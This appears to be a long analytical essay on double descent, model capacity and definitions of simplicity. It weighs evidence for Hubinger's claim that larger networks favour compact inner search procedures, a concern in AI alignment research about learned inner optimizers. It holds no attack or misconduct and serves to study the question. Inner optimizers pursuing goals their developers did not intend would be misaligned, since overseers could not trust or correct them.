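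Nakkiran and colleagues report that many of the double descent effects they found in deep networks also disappear with optimal early stopping. Their definition of effective model complexity predicts this, because training that stops before the model fits its training set has an effective complexity below the number of examples and never reaches the threshold. They found one exception, in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, where test error still peaked at an intermediate model size. They never saw more data hurt performance under optimal early stopping, though they knew of no reason why it could not.

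In the comments on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around*, a reader posting as samsamoa objected that double descent appears only in networks trained far longer than necessary, and that developers stop training early in all realistic settings. Samsamoa argued that studying the unusual point where training loss reaches zero would therefore give confusing results. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but he thought the broader lesson survived, that bigger models have better inductive biases as well as more capacity to fit data. Samsamoa still objected to the idea of a sharp change from one benefit to the other, and suspected that both improve performance smoothly across the whole range of model sizes.

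Samsamoa's picture is plausible, but it weakens some of Hubinger's evidence. When two networks both reach zero training error, they fit the training data equally well, so any difference in test error reflects how well they generalize. If both stop training earlier, the larger one usually fits the training data better too, and test error alone can't separate that benefit from better generalization.

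### Penalizing large weights

Shah had objected that developers penalize large weights from the first step of training, so a preference for small weights should help at the threshold too. For linear regression, theory largely bears him out. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied ridge regression, which minimizes the squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. They used the setting described earlier, with n examples, d independent Gaussian inputs, true weights β and noise of variance s². The best penalty turns out to be λ = d s² / |β|², whatever the number of examples, and the average squared distance from the true weights is then the average of

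Σᵣ s² / (σᵣ² + λ)

where the sum runs over all d directions. Without the penalty, the denominator below the threshold would be σᵣ² alone, and a single weak direction could make the error explode. With it, no direction can contribute more than s²/λ, which equals |β|²/d. The whole sum therefore can't exceed |β|², the score of a model with all its weights at zero.

The formula also implies that more data never hurts on average under the best penalty. Adding a training example can raise singular values but cannot lower them, so every term in the sum stays the same or shrinks. This holds for all true weights and all finite n and d, and for penalties larger than the best one.

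For s² = |β|² = 1 and large n, the sum is (√(1 + 4q²) − 1) / 2q, where q = d/n. The next table compares this with the values for the minimum-norm solution with n = 100.

| d | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | Infinite | 0.62 |
| 110 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 1000 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The peak and the second descent are both gone. The error in the right-hand column still rises with d, because a problem with more unknown weights is harder to solve from the same 100 examples. To compare models of different sizes on one fixed problem, the 2020 paper gives each model d random combinations of a larger set of inputs. In this setup, with the best penalty for each size, a bigger model is never worse than a smaller one.

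The theorems concern averages, so an unlucky sample can still produce a bump. With the best penalty, λ = 1, the example with one, two and three training points gives squared distances of 1.65, 2.23 and 0.11, compared with 1.70, 17 and 0.43 for the unpenalized fits. The theorems also require inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction. Nakkiran and Venkat's group constructed a case, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that varies from input to input, in which extra data hurts even under the best ridge penalty. For Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than others, they conjectured but did not prove that extra data never hurts under that penalty. They also found experimentally, without a proof, that a well-chosen penalty on the weights removed or reduced the peak in convolutional networks.

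### Did the second descent come from a change of method?

Shah also objected that Belkin and colleagues had changed their method at the threshold. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) developed this criticism formally for decision trees, boosting and linear regression, but not for deep networks.

Decision trees show most clearly how double descent can depend on the way parameters are added. Each leaf of a tree needs at least one training example, so a tree grown on 10,000 images of digits can't have more than 10,000 leaves. To keep adding parameters past that point, Belkin and colleagues averaged a growing number of full-size trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the trees got bigger. With the size of each tree fixed,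 error only fell as they added trees. The double descent curve comes from growing the trees to full size first and then adding more of them. By starting to add trees sooner, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it.

Gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, behaved the same way. Belkin and colleagues added rounds of boosting until the training error was near zero, then averaged several boosted models. Test error fell again once they began averaging.

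In the linear regression experiments by Belkin and colleagues, adding random features also changes the kind of solution at the threshold, from the only least-squares fit to the one with the smallest norm among many perfect fits. Curth and colleagues prove that this minimum-norm fit is equivalent to a two-stage procedure. For n training examples, the procedure first finds n directions that summarize the inputs, without using the labels, and then fits n weights to those directions by ordinary least squares. With 10,000 training digits, the labels therefore determine only 10,000 weights, and adding features beyond that number improves the directions without increasing the number of weights fitted to the labels.

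Curth and colleagues could vary two quantities, the number of directions in the fit and the number of excess features behind them. Varying either one alone produced a conventional curve. By alternating between them, they could move the peak away from the point where features equal examples and produce as many peaks as they liked. They also devised a measure of the effective number of parameters a model uses on new inputs. This measure stops rising past the threshold, and error plotted against it returns to something like the textbook U.

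Belkin and colleagues were still right that, in the models they tried, test error falls as the parameter count goes past the number of examples. Curth and colleagues dispute the claim that this fall contradicts classical statistics, and they show that the peak in these models is tied to the way the experimenter adds parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues kept the training procedure the same for neural networks of every width, so the objection about a change of method does not apply to their curves. But parameter count may not measure a network's complexity at all, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* raises this as a general weakness of double descent results for non-linear models.

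### Are language models past the threshold?

Even if Hubinger were right on every point about the peak, his comparison covers only models that fit their training data perfectly, and Shah expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized. Hubinger almost certainly wrote the reply under Shah's newsletter that accepted this, since it repeats the final sentence of his newly revised post nearly word for word.

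As a fallback, Hubinger's post argues that inductive biases still matter a lot for models short of the threshold, because a network trained for only a few steps has not learned much from its data. He thought they matter little only at the threshold itself. This may well be right, but it is a claim about inductive bias in general. The double descent experiments give it no particular support, because they isolate the effect of inductive bias only where training error is zero.

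Part of the disagreement was about what "overparameterized" means. Another reader of the newsletter pointed out that a system can be overparameterized without fitting its data, as long as it could fit them with enough optimization. In response to Shah's example of humans, the reader said that the brain has about 30,000 synapses for every second of a person's life. Shah thought this a fair point, but said one would also have to count everything else the brain has to do, such as controlling movement. A more recent essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, disagrees with Shah. It proposes that human brains are extremely overparameterized and train on small, varied, heavily filtered data, while language models are the opposite, which would explain why the two are clever in such different ways. This is a conjecture, and humans seem a poor case for settling the question. Researchers can measure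 how much language models can store.

### Measuring capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) made the measurement with random text, which has no patterns to learn. They generated sequences of 64 tokens (the units, roughly word fragments, in which language models process text), picking each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. Since the sequences are unrelated, a model can predict its training sequences better than chance only by storing them. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on datasets of many sizes and measured how much each model reduced the number of bits needed to encode its training data.

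The total number of bits each model stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no storage.

The figure is uncertain. Morris and colleagues call it a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the best way to pack data into the weights. But they also mention earlier work that used a different method and got a lower estimate, about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran random-data experiments modelled on theirs, with transformers of six widths, and got about 0.8 bits. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count, so that relationship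 looks better supported than any particular number of bits per parameter. A range from 0.8 to 4 bits covers all of these measurements.

Morris and colleagues also found sample-wise double descent. Test loss (the language-model counterpart of test error) got worse as the training set grew towards the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. With random sequences this improvement is limited, because random tokens can't be predicted better than chance and a model can only stop making confident wrong guesses. With real web text, the model memorized particular passages while the data was within its capacity. Beyond that point, memorization gave way to patterns that also helped on new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalization.

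In these experiments, models perform well on new text on the underparameterized side of the threshold. Hubinger's explanation of the second descent, that training chooses the best of many perfect fits, can't account for this, because no perfect fit exists once the data exceed a model's capacity. But if language models have too little capacity for their data, they can't rely on a long memorized list, so they are under pressure to compress whether or not double descent is real.

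### The numbers for pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict a huge collection of general text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits. If it is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, that is 0.18 bit per token.

Much of a text is predictable to anyone who knows the language, so fitting it perfectly doesn't require storing every token in full. Suppose that after everything general has been learned, each token still contains one bit of information that the model can't predict, which is a low estimate. Fitting the training text perfectly would then take 1.4 trillion bits, between five and six times what the model can hold.

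Morris and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a version of Meta's Llama 3 (2024) with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bit per token. A perfect fit at one bit per token would need about 520 times as much. The capacity would be too small even if every bit of the weights stored training text. The weights take up about 32 gigabytes on disk, or 256 billion bits, which is only 0.017 bit per token.

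The table repeats the calculation with both estimates of capacity. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Model and data | Bits per token at 0.8 per parameter | Bits per token at 3.6 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.05 | 0.24 |
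| 8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 640 | 2,880 |

At the higher estimate, a model would need about 4.2 trillion parameters to store one bit for each of 15 trillion tokens. A developer could in principle train a model that large on the same text, but on these numbers even a trillion-parameter model falls well short of the threshold. Shah's 2019 prediction has held up for pretraining.

The calculation treats all tokens alike, but real data is uneven, and some passages occur many times. A model far too small to fit its whole training set can still reproduce some passages word for word, particularly those repeated often. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their text and found that, with large enough datasets, the model could complete training passages no more often than passages it had not seen. A model trained on web text that still contained duplicates would probably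 show more exact recall.

Scaling studies, which measure how language models improve with size and data, generally show no double descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* attributes this to early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. The lack of capacity shown by these numbers is another reason, and perhaps a better one, because a model that cannot fit its data will not show a peak however long it trains. It also counts against a comparison in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, which links the good results of overparameterized networks to the scaling laws of language models. Bigger language models do perform better, but on this evidence they are approaching the threshold from the left, where the textbook account already expects improvement from falling bias.

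### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the network by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. The last row of the table represents a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each. The model could hold 2,880 bits for every token in this set, or 640 at the lower estimate, while 17 bits are enough to write out any token from a vocabulary of 100,000. At the higher estimate, the model would have room to store a set of about 1.7 billion tokens.

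The same network can be underparameterized in pretraining and overparameterized in fine-tuning, because the threshold by definition depends on the training set as much as on the network. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, adding examples turned an effectively overparameterized procedure into an underparameterized one. Fine-tuning has the opposite effect because it uses only a tiny fraction as many examples as pretraining.

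A network with enough capacity to fit the data may still not fit it, because effective model complexity also depends on the length of training. A developer who makes one or two passes over the data with small steps may stop well before the training error approaches zero. Capacity measured in a network trained from scratch may also overstate what is available in a pretrained one, whose weights already encode a great deal. The full network has enough excess capacity to offset much of this, but the margin is much thinner for methods that freeze the network and train only a small add-on. An add-on with 10 million parameters could hold about 3.6 bits per token of the example set at the higher estimate and 0.8 at the lower, so it might fall on either side of the threshold or close to it. A peak is therefore at least conceivable for an add-on of that size, but developers would be unlikely to see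 one when training the full network, which is far past the threshold.

If many settings of the weights fit a fine-tuning set, inductive bias determines which one training finds, as Hubinger said. But the bias need not be the same as in training from scratch. In linear regression, gradient descent finds the perfect fit closest to its starting point, which is the minimum-norm solution only if it starts from zero. The single training point (−1, 3), with its wrong label of 3, gave weights of (−0.3, 0.9) and a squared distance of 1.70 from the truth. If earlier training had already found the true weights, (1, 1), gradient descent from there would end at (0.9, 1.3), which fits the wrong label just as exactly but has a squared distance of only 0.10. Fine-tuning a language model is very different from linear regression, but the example suggests that its result may depend more on the pretrained weights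 than on any general preference for small weights.

It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, meets the conditions. The model produces its own training text as it goes, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples, and the definition of effective model complexity does not carry over directly. The nearest equivalent of a perfect fit is full reward on every training task. A model could reach that by learning to solve the tasks or, if the tasks stay the same, by memorizing the answers. Ten thousand answers of 100 bits each come to a million bits, and the 8-billion-parameter model can hold 28.8 billion. By that count, reinforcement learning on a fixed list of tasks is heavily overparameterized, and we can infer little from a very high reward on the list about how the model earned it. Developers who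 keep generating new tasks make memorizing harder and move training back towards the regime of pretraining. Neither Nakkiran and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues ran experiments with reinforcement learning, so any claim about whether something like double descent occurs there is extrapolation.

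## Does double descent show that larger models are simpler?

The double descent experiments measured training error and test error, and Hubinger inferred that larger models are simpler. Even for a network that fits all its training data, as one can in fine-tuning, his argument requires the larger of two perfect fits to be the simpler one. Whether it is depends on which of three meanings of "simple" is used. A model can be called simple because its weights are small, as measured by the sum of their squares, because its output is smooth, so that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output, or because it has a short description, meaning that a short program can reproduce it. Belkin and colleagues meant small weights and smooth output, while Hubinger's argument about search procedures requires a short description.

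### Small weights and long descriptions

In linear regression, once a model can fit a dataset perfectly, adding inputs can't increase the smallest sum of squared weights needed for a perfect fit. The larger model can always keep the old weights and give the new inputs a weight of zero.

A smaller norm does not necessarily mean a simpler model. In the earlier example with two training points, the only perfect fit was (−3, 0), which multiplies the first component of the input by −3 and has a sum of squared weights of 9. If a larger model receives nine copies of the first component instead of one, the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of −1/3 on each copy, and the sum of squares drops to 1. With 900 copies it is 0.01. But the model still multiplies the first component by −3, so it makes the same errors and is no smoother or easier to describe. Belkin and colleagues avoided this particular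 artefact by putting their norms on a common scale.

Description length is harder to compare, but there is a simple argument that it barely changes with size for perfect fits. Suppose someone already has the training inputs and the recipe for computing extra features from them. They can recover every training label from a perfect fit, so the fit's shortest description can't be much shorter than that of the labels. They can also compute the minimum-norm fit from the labels with a short program, so its shortest description can't be much longer either. The program needs the number of features, but 20 bits are enough to write down any number up to a million. Past the threshold, the weights shrink as the model grows, while the length of the shortest description stays about the same.

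The same reasoning applies to a neural network if someone can repeat its training run from the labels, the code and a random seed. Wrong labels also set a minimum length. In a set of 50,000 examples with ten classes, where 15% have a random wrong label, recording which labels are wrong and what they were changed to takes about 1.09 bits per example, or about 54,000 bits in total. Every network that fits the set perfectly, whether narrow or wide, has to contain those bits.

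Hubinger himself doubted that larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because their weights contain noise. The argument above is a bigger problem for his view, because it applies even if the noise is removed. If larger models have shorter descriptions, it must be in a more practical sense, such as compressed file size.

### A random walk and a square wave

A commenter under *Inductive biases stick around* proposed that people in the debate stop using the word "simple", because they usually mean either smoothness or minimum description length. The commenter gave examples that have one property but not the other. A random walk that moves up or down by one at each step according to a coin flip is smooth, because it never jumps, but recording 1,000 steps takes 1,000 bits. A tall square wave, which leaps back and forth between 0 and 100, isn't smooth, but one sentence describes it completely.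 Among common techniques, a penalty on squared weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, shortens the description without making the model smoother.

The commenter knew of no argument that smoothness and description length should be related. There is one, but it is weak for data with many variables, which is the kind that matters here. Suppose a function of one variable between 0 and 1 has a slope that never exceeds L, and we only need its values to within ε. Recording it at about L/ε points is enough, so the maximum description length falls as L does. With p variables, the number of points is about (L/ε)ᵖ. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so even if L/ε is only 10, the maximum is around 10⁷⁸⁴ points, which is too high to rule anything out. Smoothness therefore limits description length substantially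 for a one-dimensional curve like the one Belkin and colleagues plotted, but hardly at all for an image classifier.

The commenter expected a bias towards short descriptions to matter eventually, since any highly capable system would seem to benefit from removing redundancy from its own thinking. But they were not convinced that SGD already has such a bias, particularly if SGD succeeds by settling in broad minima.

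### Inferring simplicity from good predictions

Hubinger wrote in a footnote that if one of two equally good fits generalizes better, "it must be because it's simpler".

Occam's razor is normally used to predict that a simple hypothesis will probably do well. The reverse inference, from doing well to being simple, is legitimate if the razor is right on average and the difference in simplicity is large. Suppose that the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in its description. Of two hypotheses that fit equally well, one that is shorter by one bit is only twice as likely to be right, but one that is shorter by ten bits is about 1,000 times as likely. With a difference that large, learning which hypothesis is right is good evidence about which is shorter. But two neural networks with different test errors are both wrong, and the better one may simply have errors that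 matter less.

The inference fails even in this report's smallest example. With only the training point (−1, 3) and its wrong label of 3, a line of weight settings fits perfectly. The true weights, (1, 1), are not on that line. These are four of the perfect fits.

| Weights | What the model computes | Sum of squares | Squared distance from the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | −3 times the first component | 9 | 17 |
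| (0, 1) | The second component | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.3 times the first plus 0.9 times the second | 0.9 | 1.70 |
| (0.9, 1.3) | 0.9 times the first plus 1.3 times the second | 2.5 | 0.10 |

The model in the last row generalizes best by a wide margin. It has larger weights than the two models above it, and a longer description than the model that copies the second component. Hubinger could correctly reply that Occam's razor is a claim about averages over many problems, so one small example can't refute it. But then the footnote's "must" has to become "probably", and how probable it is depends on how well the prior matches real problems, which we can't learn from double descent.

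The footnote is circular if "simpler" means whatever a successful inductive bias prefers, because the model that generalizes better is then simpler by definition. That definition tells us nothing about search procedures, which are supposed to be simple because a short program can express them. If "simpler" has an independent meaning, such as description length, the claim isn't circular, but someone has to measure the description length. Another commenter on the post believed the opposite, that larger models are more complex, and concluded that something crazy must be happening in double descent. Test error alone can't show which view is right.

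### Falling variance

Shah eventually adopted the explanation from the 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues on bias and variance. That explanation attributes the peak to variance and doesn't mention simplicity. Variance here is a property of the training procedure as a whole, not of a single trained network, and a procedure can have low variance whether the networks it produces are easy or hard to describe.

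Random forests show that a model with lower variance can be simpler in one sense but not in another. If 100 decision trees each fit every training label exactly, so does their average. Averaging would cut the variance to a hundredth if the trees' errors on new data were independent, but the reduction is smaller because real trees learn from the same data. The forest usually predicts better than a single tree while fitting the training data equally well, so by the reasoning in Hubinger's footnote it must be simpler. It is smoother, because averaging softens the abrupt steps in each tree's output. But it is not more compressed, since written out in full it is 100 times as long as a single tree.

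A wide network may work partly like this, by averaging over many noisy features. If so, its second descent is evidence that large models are smooth and stable, but gives no reason to expect that they contain a compact algorithm.

### Counting the weights that the data determine

Another alternative is to replace the parameter count with a better measure of complexity. Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed one in 2020, which Wilson describes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Around a trained network's weights, the training loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let λᵢ be the curvature of the loss in direction i, and let α be a constant that sets how much curvature counts as a lot. The effective dimensionality is

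N = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

A direction with curvature far above α adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below α adds nearly 0. With α = 1 and four curvatures of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 2. The network has four weights, but the data determine only about two of them.

Effective dimensionality has the clearest connection to description length of the measures in this debate, since a weight that can change without affecting the loss doesn't need to be stored precisely. Wilson reports that as ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 become wider, effective dimensionality rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls along with the test loss. This looks like what Hubinger wanted, a measure of "essential complexity" that goes down in larger models.

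Wilson also uses effective dimensionality to explain double descent in linear models. He argues that as inputs are added past the threshold, the signal spreads over more weights, the data determine each weight less strongly, and effective dimensionality decreases. He shows this pattern in a linear model where each input is the correct output plus noise, but it isn't general. With 100 training examples and independent Gaussian inputs, as in the earlier table of errors, and with α = 1, the average effective dimensionality is about 49 for 50 inputs, 90 for 100, 99 for 200 and 99.9 for 1,000. It keeps rising towards 100 throughout the second descent.

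The error falls in this case for nearly the opposite reason. Extra inputs raise the curvature in all 100 directions that the training examples span, which leaves no weak directions along which label noise can produce huge weights. Effective dimensionality would fall if the experimenter shrank the inputs fast enough as the model grew, because it depends on the inputs' scale relative to α. Wilson acknowledges a related weakness, that measures of flatness change when someone rewrites the same network with different parameters. The ResNet result may well be informative about ResNets, but double descent does not guarantee that effective dimensionality falls.

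### Soft preferences and compressed files

Wilson argues more broadly that double descent, benign overfitting and the success of overparameterized models were never mysterious, and he attributes all of them to what he calls soft inductive biases. A soft bias favors some solutions without ruling any out, whereas the older approach to overfitting was to restrict a model so that it couldn't represent bad solutions. His main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty of γʲ times the squared weight on xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a weight of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x and 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰, so the model uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. A polynomial of degree 150 with this type of penalty follows simple data closely, but can also fit pure noise exactly.

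He argues that statistical theory covered such models decades ago. Suppose that a compressed file of C bits is enough to store a trained model. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound depends on the size of the file, not on the number of parameters or the model's ability to fit random labels. For a model with zero training error on 50,000 examples, and with δ = 0.05, the upper bound on test error is about 8% for a file of 1,000 bits, 26% for 10,000 bits, and 83% for 100,000 bits. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to at most 16.6%.

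Such bounds are much less informative when a network fits noise. A network that perfectly fits 15% wrong labels on 50,000 examples needs a file of at least 54,000 bits, as calculated above, so this formula can't guarantee a test error below 61%. A model that ignored the noise would be wrong on only 15% of similarly noisy test labels. Benign overfitting is consistent with the bound, but the bound doesn't explain why the error ends up close to the best achievable. The minimum-norm calculations explain this for some linear models.

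Wilson also makes the strongest case that larger networks have shorter descriptions. He says a large network takes up less memory than a small one once both have been trained and compressed. If that holds generally, Hubinger was right about description length as well as smoothness. Besides the results on effective dimensionality, Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who tracked double descent with bounds like the one above and found that during the second descent larger networks had similar training error but could be more compressible. He also cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that larger language models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity.

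The result about language models concerns what the models write, not how long their own descriptions are. Even an enormous program can print a short repeating pattern. The compression result is more relevant, but a compressed file gives only an upper limit on description length. The smaller network may also have had a short description that the compression method failed to find. Larger networks have more redundant weights, which could make them easier to compress with the available tools. Wilson calls the reason for the stronger compression bias an open question. His best guess is that flat solutions take up a growing share of the space of possible weights as networks get larger, so training is more likely to find one. He therefore believes the optimizer matters much less than people usually think.

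### What random networks compute

That last claim can be tested without an optimizer, by drawing all of a network's weights at random, seeing what function the network computes, and repeating this many times. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied the resulting distribution of functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). According to a summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), they showed that the probability of drawing a function can fall approximately exponentially as its complexity rises. If the probability halves with each bit of complexity, a 10-bit function turns up about once in 1,000 draws and a 30-bit function about once in a billion. They also found that this bias toward simple functions weakens, and generalization gets worse, when the networks operate in a more chaotic regime.

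This is the best evidence that Hubinger was right to associate neural networks with something like a preference for short descriptions. But Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so the result depends on substitutes for it, which may assign a compact search procedure a very different complexity than a programmer would. The exponential pattern also describes differences between functions within one kind of network, so it doesn't show whether the preference gets stronger as the network grows.

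Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, address the effect of size theoretically. They consider what they call the dumbest possible learning rule, which picks a network at random from all those that fit the training data, with no regard for simplicity. Suppose that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data. The learner uses a much larger network, W units wide and D layers deep. Madhow and Wang prove that its error on new data is at most on the order of

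w × d × W × D / n

up to logarithmic factors and constants, where n is the number of training examples. The reason is that the small network can sit inside the large one in an enormous number of ways. The weights that lead from spare units into useful ones have to be close to zero, but the other weights of the spare units can be almost anything.

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product on top is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Doubling the width doubles the product and quadruples the number of weights. So the learner needs far fewer examples than the number of weights would suggest, but the bound still gets worse as the network grows. Madhow and Wang call this effect relatively mild. An upper bound can't show that larger networks do worse, but this one doesn't support the idea that they do better by being simpler.

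They also prove a version for corrupted labels. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the upper bound on the error is on the order of the width times that fraction. With 1% wrong labels, the bound is above 100%, and so guarantees nothing, for any network more than about 100 units wide, even before counting the constants.

### Guessing until the data fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested random sampling experimentally by drawing weights uniformly at random until a network classified every training example correctly. This procedure, which they called guess and check, has no optimizer bias. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. Based on this result, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize because good solutions occupy much more of weight space than bad ones.

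The training sets had to be tiny, because a network whose answers were random would fit 32 examples from two classes only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. According to Chiang's slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the networks were versions of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Such a network can fit its training images perfectly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, but random sampling rarely found solutions that bad. Accuracy improved with width. SGD and guess and check look similar only when compared at the same level of training loss, after rescaling the weights, according to the slides. Without that step, SGD does much better.

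Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity to how Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 make a network's outputs very large. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are so small that SGD effectively stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from this initialization, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. The standard initialization did not help guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change which class the network picks. SGD also usually improved networks found by guess and check, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly.

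Peleg and Hein then varied width and depth separately. Widening the networks clearly improved SGD's accuracy, while guess and check's accuracy stayed about the same. The probability that a random network fitted the data also stayed the same. So the benefit of width came from gradient training. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed level, which suggests that the harm from depth came from the architecture. They add that deeper networks often do better when there is enough data, and these experiments used at most 32 examples.

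They also measured a margin closely related to smoothness. For each image, they divided the difference between the network's two outputs by the steepest slope of that difference on any training or test image. A large margin means the network is confident about the image without its output changing sharply at any of those images, so the image is probably far from the boundary between the classes. The margin grew strongly with width under SGD but only slightly under guess and check, and it shrank with depth under both. This directly supports the claim that larger trained networks are smoother, at least for width.

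However, the result depends on the measure. Chiang and colleagues divided by the product of the layers' weight norms, and guess and check then seemed to improve with width at equal loss. With Peleg and Hein's measure, which concerns the smoothness of the output rather than the size of the weights, it got worse with width for the same networks.

A result from Peleg and Hein also complicates the claim that larger networks are better because they contain simpler solutions. They trained the narrowest network on 400 images, and it fitted them all and predicted well. So the narrowest network also had a good solution for the original small training set, but SGD didn't find it with so few examples. A wider network may make good solutions easier to reach without making them simpler.

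### More data, and a different answer for width

Guess and check is too slow for larger training sets, so Pakman and colleagues estimated the same quantity with a method from physics. They used networks in which each weight is either 1 or −1 and ran a random walk through the possible settings of the weights. They steered it away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. This let them estimate how many settings have each combination, including the rare settings that fit all the training data. They used up to 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The larger runs took up to 645 hours.

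The table gives test accuracy on MNIST in percent. The random sampling column shows the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

| Training images | Units in the hidden layer | Random sampling | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| 30 | 128 | 30.9 | 59.5 |
| 300 | 64 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
| 300 | 128 | 68.7 | 84.1 |
| 600 | 64 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| 600 | 128 | 77.1 | 89.0 |

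The advantage of gradient descent shrinks from about 30 points to about 12 or 13 as the training set grows. Most, but not all, of the other comparisons show a similar decline. This helps explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD, while E. Yang and colleagues (2026), who used much more data, found that typical perfect fits often matched well-tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues note that the match disappeared in one of Yang and colleagues' cases once the networks were wide enough.

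Random sampling also improved with width in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, unlike in Peleg and Hein's. Across both image datasets, doubling the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random sampling in five of six comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Gradient descent on the full training set gained about the same, and SGD on small batches gained 4.6 points, although its results varied a lot from run to run. Adding a layer helped random sampling in three comparisons and hurt it in three, while gradient descent on the full set did worse in all six. Pakman and colleagues think the disagreements about width and depth come from the particular networks and datasets. Their networks are also unusual because each weight can take only two values.

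The most defensible version of "larger is simpler" is therefore about smoothness. When networks fit the same small training set exactly, SGD tends to produce a smoother function in a wider network, though the architecture may account for some of the improvement in accuracy. Depth doesn't have the same effect. Small weights often accompany smoothness, but weight size as a measure of simplicity depends on how the model is scaled. Hubinger's case for inner optimizers needs the claim about short descriptions. That claim might still be true, and the compression results that Wilson cites are a reason to take it seriously, but it needs separate evidence, because the second descent would look the same if it were false.

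## Does a bias towards simplicity favour inner optimizers?

Even if new evidence showed that training prefers models with short descriptions, Hubinger would still need to show that this preference favours inner optimizers. That depends on which programs are short and which of them a neural network can learn, and double descent isn't evidence about either question.

### Search as a short program

The 2019 argument was that a short search procedure can replace a long list of stored answers. The procedure can also get details from the situation it faces, so training doesn't have to encode them in the weights.

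In maze solving, for example, the saving could be large. Suppose each maze has 20 junctions with two ways to turn, so a list of correct turns takes 20 bits per maze. Suppose also that a program that tries out routes takes 2,000 bits (an invented figure). The list is shorter for fewer than 100 mazes, but for a million mazes it takes 20 million bits. The search program still takes 2,000 bits, and it also works on mazes that were not in the training data.

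A stored list is the weakest alternative to search, because a bias towards short descriptions favours general methods over lists. But search is only one kind of general method. For example, someone who keeps one hand on the left wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect. That rule is probably shorter than a search program, and it never compares two routes.

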